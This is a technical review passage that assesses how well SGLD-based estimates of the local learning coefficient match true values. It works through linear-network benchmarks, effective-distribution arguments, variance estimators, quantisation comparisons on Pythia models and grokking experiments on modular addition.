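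According to Furman and Lau, the original evidence for the SGLD estimator was limited to tests on two-parameter models and low variation between runs on larger ones. They therefore tested it on random linear networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. At each size they tuned the settings once, then ran 54 to 100 experiments. They used β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, of which they kept the last tenth. Some chains diverged, but otherwise the estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range of sizes. This was also true when the chains started from a trained solution instead of the known one, so using the same data for training and estimation did no visible harm. Lau and colleagues include the same experiment in the later version of their paper.

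This is strong evidence that the Gaussian pull, the small batches and the finite chains need not cause large errors, even with 100 million parameters. But the comparison used the global coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at the minimum being tested. In the network with two 10 × 10 layers, the LLC is 47 at minima where both matrices have rank 5, but 50 where one of them is invertible. If the estimate were 47 at a minimum with an invertible matrix, it would match the global coefficient exactly but be 6% below the true LLC.

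The labels also made the test easier than it would be with real data. Lau and colleagues generated them from the true network without adding noise, so every example has zero loss and zero gradient at the true parameters. Small batches therefore add almost no noise to the gradient near the starting point, and an estimate made there cannot be negative.

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation on the larger ones. Leaving out the rejection step and using batches of 32 therefore changed the estimates little here. This agreement does not show that either estimate was correct, because both samplers used the same starting point, step size, temperature and pull. If their chains were equally short, they would have missed the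 same flat directions. The labels were again free of noise.

### A benchmark for other samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland improved the test by constructing minima where they could calculate the LLC exactly. Some were the most degenerate minima of their network, where the LLC equals the global coefficient. The others were more typical minima. Calculating the LLC at these requires solving a series of optimisation problems, so they could test them only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

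They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and a version with RMSProp preconditioning. Like Adam, RMSProp takes larger steps for parameters whose recent gradients have been small. In the quadratic example, this would make the sampler move faster along the flat directions and slower along the steep ones, if those directions line up with individual parameters.

At the most degenerate minima, the RMSProp version gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, with less variation between runs. A similar method based on Adam did about equally well. Both also ranked networks by LLC more accurately than plain SGLD, which matters because many applications use only relative values. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, many of its runs diverged. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because RMSProp's estimates become absurdly large when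 the step size is too high, so the user can spot the problem.

At more typical minima, both adaptive methods consistently overestimated the LLC, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain, while plain SGLD was accurate. Two samplers that use momentum did best overall across both kinds of minima in these small networks. Nobody knows whether the overestimation also occurs in larger networks, because the exact LLCs of typical minima are too hard to compute. The case for using RMSProp at large scale therefore rests on its results at the most degenerate minima.

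Linear networks test samplers on more than the second derivatives of the loss. In the example with two 10 × 10 layers, the Hessian at the most degenerate minima has only 75 nonzero eigenvalues, which alone would give a coefficient of 37.5. Higher-order terms raise it to 47. But Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC in a linear network always equals half the *codimension* of the set of minima, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. In other models this is only an upper bound. For the loss w⁴, for example, half the codimension is 1/2 and the LLC is 1/4. Accuracy on linear networks therefore does not establish that the samplers are accurate on nonlinear networks, whose minima may be degenerate in ways that no linear network reproduces.

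It also does not validate the settings used on other models. Lau and colleagues tested linear networks of 10 and 100 million parameters with nβ at about 72,000 and ε at 0.00000002. The product of these two values is close to that in the quadratic example, so directions of a given curvature settle at about the same rate per step, but the chains were 12.5 times as long. In chains that long, a direction of curvature 0.1 would contribute almost 0.5 instead of 0.19, and one of curvature 0.01 would contribute 0.25 instead of 0.02.

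Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer language model. RMSProp gave consistent estimates during training, but plain SGLD did not. The true values are unknown, so this comparison shows only which sampler was more stable, and a sampler that always missed the same flat directions could be just as consistent.

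## What local learning coefficient estimates measure in trained networks

On linear networks, SGLD recovers a known LLC when it starts at an exact minimum and runs long enough. Most trained networks are not at a minimum, and researchers set nβ far below its theoretical value (30 instead of 8.1 million for the transformers that Carroll and colleagues studied). The estimates still look stable and often change smoothly during training. One explanation is that they describe a simpler learning problem than the one defined by the real data.

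### A simplified data distribution

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue that LLC estimates ignore weak patterns in the data. To define a pattern, they use a table of contexts x and continuations y, with entries

q(y | x) √q(x)

where q is the probability in the data. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simple tables, called *modes*, each with a strength called its singular value. The *effective distribution* is the probability distribution closest to the real one among those that the strongest modes can express.

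Suppose a language has four equally common tokens, each either English or French and either upper or lower case. The next token is in the same language as the last one with probability 0.9 and, independently, in the same case with probability 0.505. The modes are:

| Mode | Singular value |
|---|---|
| All tokens equally likely | 0.5 |
| Language tends to stay the same | 0.4 |
| Case tends to stay the same | 0.005 |
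| Interaction of language and case | 0.004 |

If we drop the two weakest modes, the language still stays the same 90% of the time under the effective distribution, but the two cases are equally likely.

Now take a model with two parameters, the log-odds of keeping the language and the log-odds of keeping the case. Training has set the language parameter correctly, at 2.2, but left the case parameter at 0, when its best value is 0.02. These weights minimise the loss on the effective distribution. On the real one, the loss could still fall by 0.00005. If we treat the loss as quadratic and ignore the pull towards the starting weights, exact sampling gives these estimates:

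| nβ | Effective distribution | Real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.9985 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8.1 million | 1 | −404 |

At nβ = 30 the two estimates are almost equal, so the value is sensible even though the weights are not a minimum for the real data. Raising nβ makes the weak pattern visible. Chen and Murfet therefore think of inverse temperature as setting the resolution at which the estimate describes the loss.

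Their general argument compares two SGLD chains:

1. Start both chains from the same weights with the same random noise. One uses the real data and the other uses the effective distribution.
2. Assume that the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A wherever the chains go. Each step can then push the chains only slightly apart.
3. The pull towards the starting weights draws the chains back together, so the distance between them stays bounded.
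4. Assume that the two losses differ by less than B at any point. The average sampled losses are then close, and so are the estimates.

With a constant step size and enough data, the estimates differ by less than about

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

where γ is the localisation strength, Q limits how fast the loss changes as the weights move, and M limits how fast the gradient changes. For the language model Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300, and they consider a Q below 10 reasonable. If Q is 10 and M is 20, the bound is 10A + 20B.

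The paper argues that A and B should both be small for weak patterns, because a network has limited capacity to memorise rare patterns and tends to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure A or B for any network, and it contains no LLC estimates that test the argument.

The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 with these settings and 0.00034 with Carroll and colleagues' weak pull. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers, but they cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a small ResNet. Because the condition keeps the curvature in every direction below γ/(nβ), the pull reduces each direction's contribution from ½ to less than ¼ on a quadratic loss with exact sampling, so the estimate is less than half the LLC. The theorem therefore covers only settings at which the estimate would be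 badly wrong as an absolute value. The conclusion may well hold more widely, because the proof treats all curvature as pushing the chains apart, whereas positive curvature draws them together.

The definition also has a gap. The simplest pattern in the paper is an *absolute bigram*, a context that is always followed by the same continuation, which never follows any other context. Its singular value is the square root of its probability, so rare bigrams are removed first. But once a bigram's mode is removed, the remaining modes give its context no continuation, and no probability distribution satisfies the definition. To fix this, the definition would have to specify a prediction for these contexts, such as all tokens being equally likely.

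Chen and Murfet also extracted modes from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. In one, contexts such as "in response" and "in order" predict "to", and in another, several contexts predict a closing bracket. These modes come from a table without the factor √q(x), so rare contexts count as much as common ones. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46, but singular values in the theory cannot exceed 1. The examples therefore do not show which patterns an actual estimate would miss.

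The account offers a reason why estimates stay stable away from a minimum, though Chen and Murfet say they have not completely explained this stability. Simple arithmetic may explain much of it. Starting above the minimum lowers the estimate by nβ times the amount the loss could still fall. If the loss could still fall by 0.1 and nβ = 30, the estimate is only 3 lower, which hardly matters when estimates are in the hundreds. This explanation does not require the data to have any particular pattern structure.

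Urdshals, Lau and colleagues write in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that Chen and Murfet proved that temperature acts as a "resolution dial". The theorem proves only part of this claim. It gives conditions under which the LLC estimate cannot detect weak patterns, but does not show that the estimate detects the stronger ones, or that a higher nβ reveals patterns in order of their singular values. Training networks on synthetic data with known modes and estimating the LLC at several temperatures would test both unproven parts.

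### Absolute values

An estimate can be far from the true LLC and still rank networks correctly or show when one of them changed. The claim that the absolute value is right needs the most evidence. One obstacle is that the usual estimator needs the loss at the minimum, which the analyst does not know for a partly trained network. In 2019 Toru Imai proposed using the spread of the sampled losses instead:

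estimate = (nβ)² × variance of the sampled losses

In the ideal case, the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with variance λ/(nβ)², where λ is the LLC, so the analyst can also calculate λ from the variance. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so the analyst no longer needs to know the minimum loss.

When the losses come from small batches, noise in each loss adds to their variance along the chain, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies it. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, corrects for this by evaluating the loss on N separate batches at each sampled point. The method estimates the noise from the variation among those N losses and subtracts its contribution. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of (nβ)² times the noiseless variance along the chain, whether or not the chain has converged. The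 correction does not fix errors from a chain that explored too little or took steps that were too large.

The method did well on two small problems where the LLC is ½. With nβ = 10,000, N = 64 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 in each reading, the noise should add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the uncorrected variance estimate.

| Method | Loss u² | Loss u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, with the true minimum known | 0.53 | 0.40 |
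| Mean loss, with the lowest noisy reading as the minimum | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Exact sampling at this temperature would give 0.42 for u²v², so the corrected method's estimate is close to that value but not to the LLC. The difference between 0.42 and the LLC shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows. Cai also ran the chains with exact gradients, which removes a source of error that would be present in large networks.

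Another possible way to recover the LLC is to estimate it at several temperatures and extrapolate to the theoretical one. However, two errors can move the estimate in opposite directions as nβ increases. Raising nβ moves the estimate from 0.26 towards the correct value of ½ for the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, but from 0.9985 to −404 in the example with four tokens. A trained network may have both errors, so a smooth curve over the temperatures at which SGLD is stable would not be enough to predict the estimate at the theoretical temperature.

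A direct check needs a trained nonlinear network with a known LLC. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived formulas for networks that learn modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime p. Their network has one hidden layer of K units, each of which squares its input. For a typical solution that generalises, they predict an LLC of

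½K(3p − 1)

The researchers kept the sampler's settings fixed and found that the estimates for trained networks grew linearly with both K and p, as the formula predicts. They treat the absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale factor that depends on the estimator.

This is a weak test because the scale is left free. The network has 3pK parameters, so the formula is almost exactly half the parameter count. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, and half the parameter count is 81,408. Any estimate that grows in proportion to the number of parameters would pass, including one that misses the same fraction of directions in every network.

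The formula also seems to give too high a value for this data. It takes half the number of independent ways in which changing the parameters can change the network's quadratic functions, and it assumes that all of them affect the loss. But the estimates use only the training data. With 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs and 53 outputs for each, the training set has about 59,600 output values. By the same counting rule, the LLC of the training loss can be at most half that, or about 29,800. Even with all 2,809 pairs, the limit would be only about 74,400. The LLC of the training loss should therefore level off at a width of about 377 units when p is 53. If the estimates kept growing linearly beyond that width, they would match the formula but not the LLC of the loss that SGLD samples.

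### Orderings of models and checkpoints

Rankings can survive an error that affects every network in the same way, but sampler settings need not do that. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for Pythia models. At these settings, exact sampling gives a direction of curvature a a contribution of ½ × a/(a + 10) on a quadratic loss. Compare two networks:

| | Network with 100 directions of curvature 10 | Network with 150 directions of curvature 1 |
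|---|---|---|
| LLC | 50 | 75 |
| Estimate with γ = 300 | 25 | 6.8 |
| Estimate with γ = 0.01 | 50 | 75 |

The strong pull reverses the order, and running longer chains would not restore it. Experiments are needed to tell whether real networks differ enough in curvature for this to happen, so an independent measure of complexity is valuable.

Urdshals and colleagues used compressibility as that measure. In their theory, a sender and a receiver share a network architecture. The sender transmits the weights to limited precision, then transmits the data in a code based on the network's predictions. More precise weights lengthen the first part of the message but shorten the second. The best precision leaves an excess loss of about 1/n for n examples. Specifying the weights that precisely takes a message of length about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, and the same term appears in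 the free energy. The paper proves that if some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, a code of this kind exists whose total length exceeds the ideal by λ log n to leading order.

The link from this theorem to practical compression is less formal. *Quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a limited number of levels. For a network with d weights and a tolerated rise in loss of δ, Urdshals and colleagues argue that each weight needs about

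(λ/d) log₂(1/δ) bits

They obtain this by requiring that a cell of the rounding grid have no more volume than the region of acceptable weights. A cell can meet this condition and still extend outside the region. Suppose the loss is w₁² and does not depend on w₂, so λ = ½ and d = 2. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume rule allows a grid spacing of 0.1, ignoring constants. Rounding can then move w₁ by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. The rule fails here because ordinary quantisation gives both weights the same spacing, although only w₁ needs precision.

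Urdshals and colleagues quantised Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They compared the estimated LLC at each checkpoint with the smallest number of quantisation levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimates needed more levels, as expected, and straight lines fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98 over selected ranges of checkpoints.

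The fit does not confirm the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5, the formula predicts at most half a bit per weight, since λ cannot exceed d/2, but even two levels require one bit. The formula also predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels rises linearly with the LLC. The paper's introduction describes the relationship as linear in bits, but the paper later describes it as linear in the number of levels. The two would look similar over a narrow range.

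The high R² is also weaker evidence of a correct ordering than it appears. The fits leave out the checkpoints where the relationship is not linear. Both quantities also generally rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues report that the plot of the number of levels against the training step looks much like the plot against the LLC. Any other quantity that rises smoothly over training might therefore fit nearly as well. A better test would train models with different data or learning rates and compare them at the same step.

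Other kinds of compression gave less regular results:

- *Factorisation*, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones, mostly became harder as the LLC rose, but the relationship flattened late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.
- *Noise in proportion to each weight* did more damage at higher LLCs, as expected. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated picture, probably because the size of the weights changed during training.
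- *Pruning* of attention heads gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Quantisation and the estimate should agree for the simpler reason that both perturb the weights slightly and measure how much the loss rises. With γ = 300, a direction whose curvature a is well below 10 contributes about a/20 to the estimate, so the total contribution from flat directions is roughly proportional to the sum of their curvatures. The increase in loss from rounding errors also depends on the sum of the curvatures. The results are good evidence that the estimates capture how sensitive the loss is to such perturbations in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they do not show that this sensitivity ranks models in the same order as the LLC.

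Some further evidence supports comparing estimates between networks of the same kind. Hitchcock and Hoogland could check the ranking of linear networks against exact values. Urdshals and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Lau and colleagues in which changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum moved the estimate in the direction expected of a complexity measure.

### Changes during training

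In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, does badly on other data for a long time, and then quickly learns to generalise. This makes a useful test of the local learning coefficient (LLC) because validation accuracy shows independently when the network changed. Cullen and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with p = 53 and K = 1,024, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the LLC throughout training. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy jumped, while training accuracy hardly moved. They repeated the experiment with other primes, widths and training settings. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so the validation loss could not have directly influenced the estimate.

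Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall in the estimate as a move from a complex solution that memorises to a simpler one that generalises. Their formulas do not establish that the generalising solution is simpler. For a memorising network whose first layer stays close to its random starting values, they calculate an LLC between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, or between 2,783 and 27,136 here. The value for a generalising network is 80,896. The comparison is unfair because the memorising formula counts only the second layer's weights. The generalising value could also be lower if many units duplicated each other, and would fall below 27,136 if no more than 343 of the 1,024 units were effectively distinct. But the final estimates grow with width, which Cullen and colleagues take as evidence that wider networks are not just small solutions with redundant units. The fall in the estimate is reproducible,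 but their theory does not yet explain it.

They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It followed the LLC estimate closely until the end of the grokking transition. After that, the estimate continued to fall while the trace rose. They conclude that curvature alone does not capture the network's complexity. The divergence does not require anything beyond curvature, though, because the estimate limits each direction's contribution to ½ and the trace has no such limit. With their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 5, exact sampling on a quadratic loss could give:

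| Curvatures | Trace | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 13 | 1.78 |
| 40, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 40.3 | 1.06 |

The true LLC is 2 in both rows. The estimate falls because three directions have become flatter, while the steep direction that raises the trace was already contributing nearly its maximum to the estimate. A fall in the estimate can reflect a real change in the shape of the loss even when the LLC stays the same. In grokking, this change in shape coincides with better generalisation, so the estimate is a useful signal there whatever its exact meaning.

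Without an independent sign of change, the choice of estimator can decide the result. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST for 100 epochs and applied several estimators to each. The average values were:

| Estimator | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss minus the loss at the checkpoint (the usual method) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss minus the lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
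| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the usual estimate and the corrected variance rose, while the other two measures fell. The corrected variance rose and the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, so the difference is not specific to one training run. At epoch 40, noise in the loss readings made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

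Both methods show a rise, but they disagree about its level. In the ideal case both would equal the LLC, but at epoch 100 the usual estimate is 64% higher than the corrected variance. At epoch 1, much of the difference probably comes from the slope of the loss. Cai shows that if the loss is linear, the usual estimate is negative and the variance estimate is positive by the same amount. This amount grows with the slope and with how far the pull allows the samples to travel. A large value early in training may therefore mean just that the network is still far from a minimum.

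The size of the late rise also depended on the localisation radius. When Cai set the radius to half, one, two and four times its main value, the corrected variance rose by 5.5, 48, 101 and 53 respectively. Across five networks and four radii, 19 of the 20 combinations showed an early fall followed by a late rise. The pattern disappeared when Cai removed the part of the variation in loss that a linear fit could explain, so the remaining slope may have produced some of the pattern. Cai therefore presents the number as a diagnostic that depends on the chosen radius, not as an LLC.

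The networks' average test loss fell from 0.094 to 0.075 over the same 60 epochs. Many different changes inside a network could lower test loss, so the fall does not identify one that would explain the rise. To treat such a turning point as a developmental stage, a researcher would need to find it at several temperatures, chain lengths and radii, and also find a change in the network's behaviour or internal structure at the same point in training.
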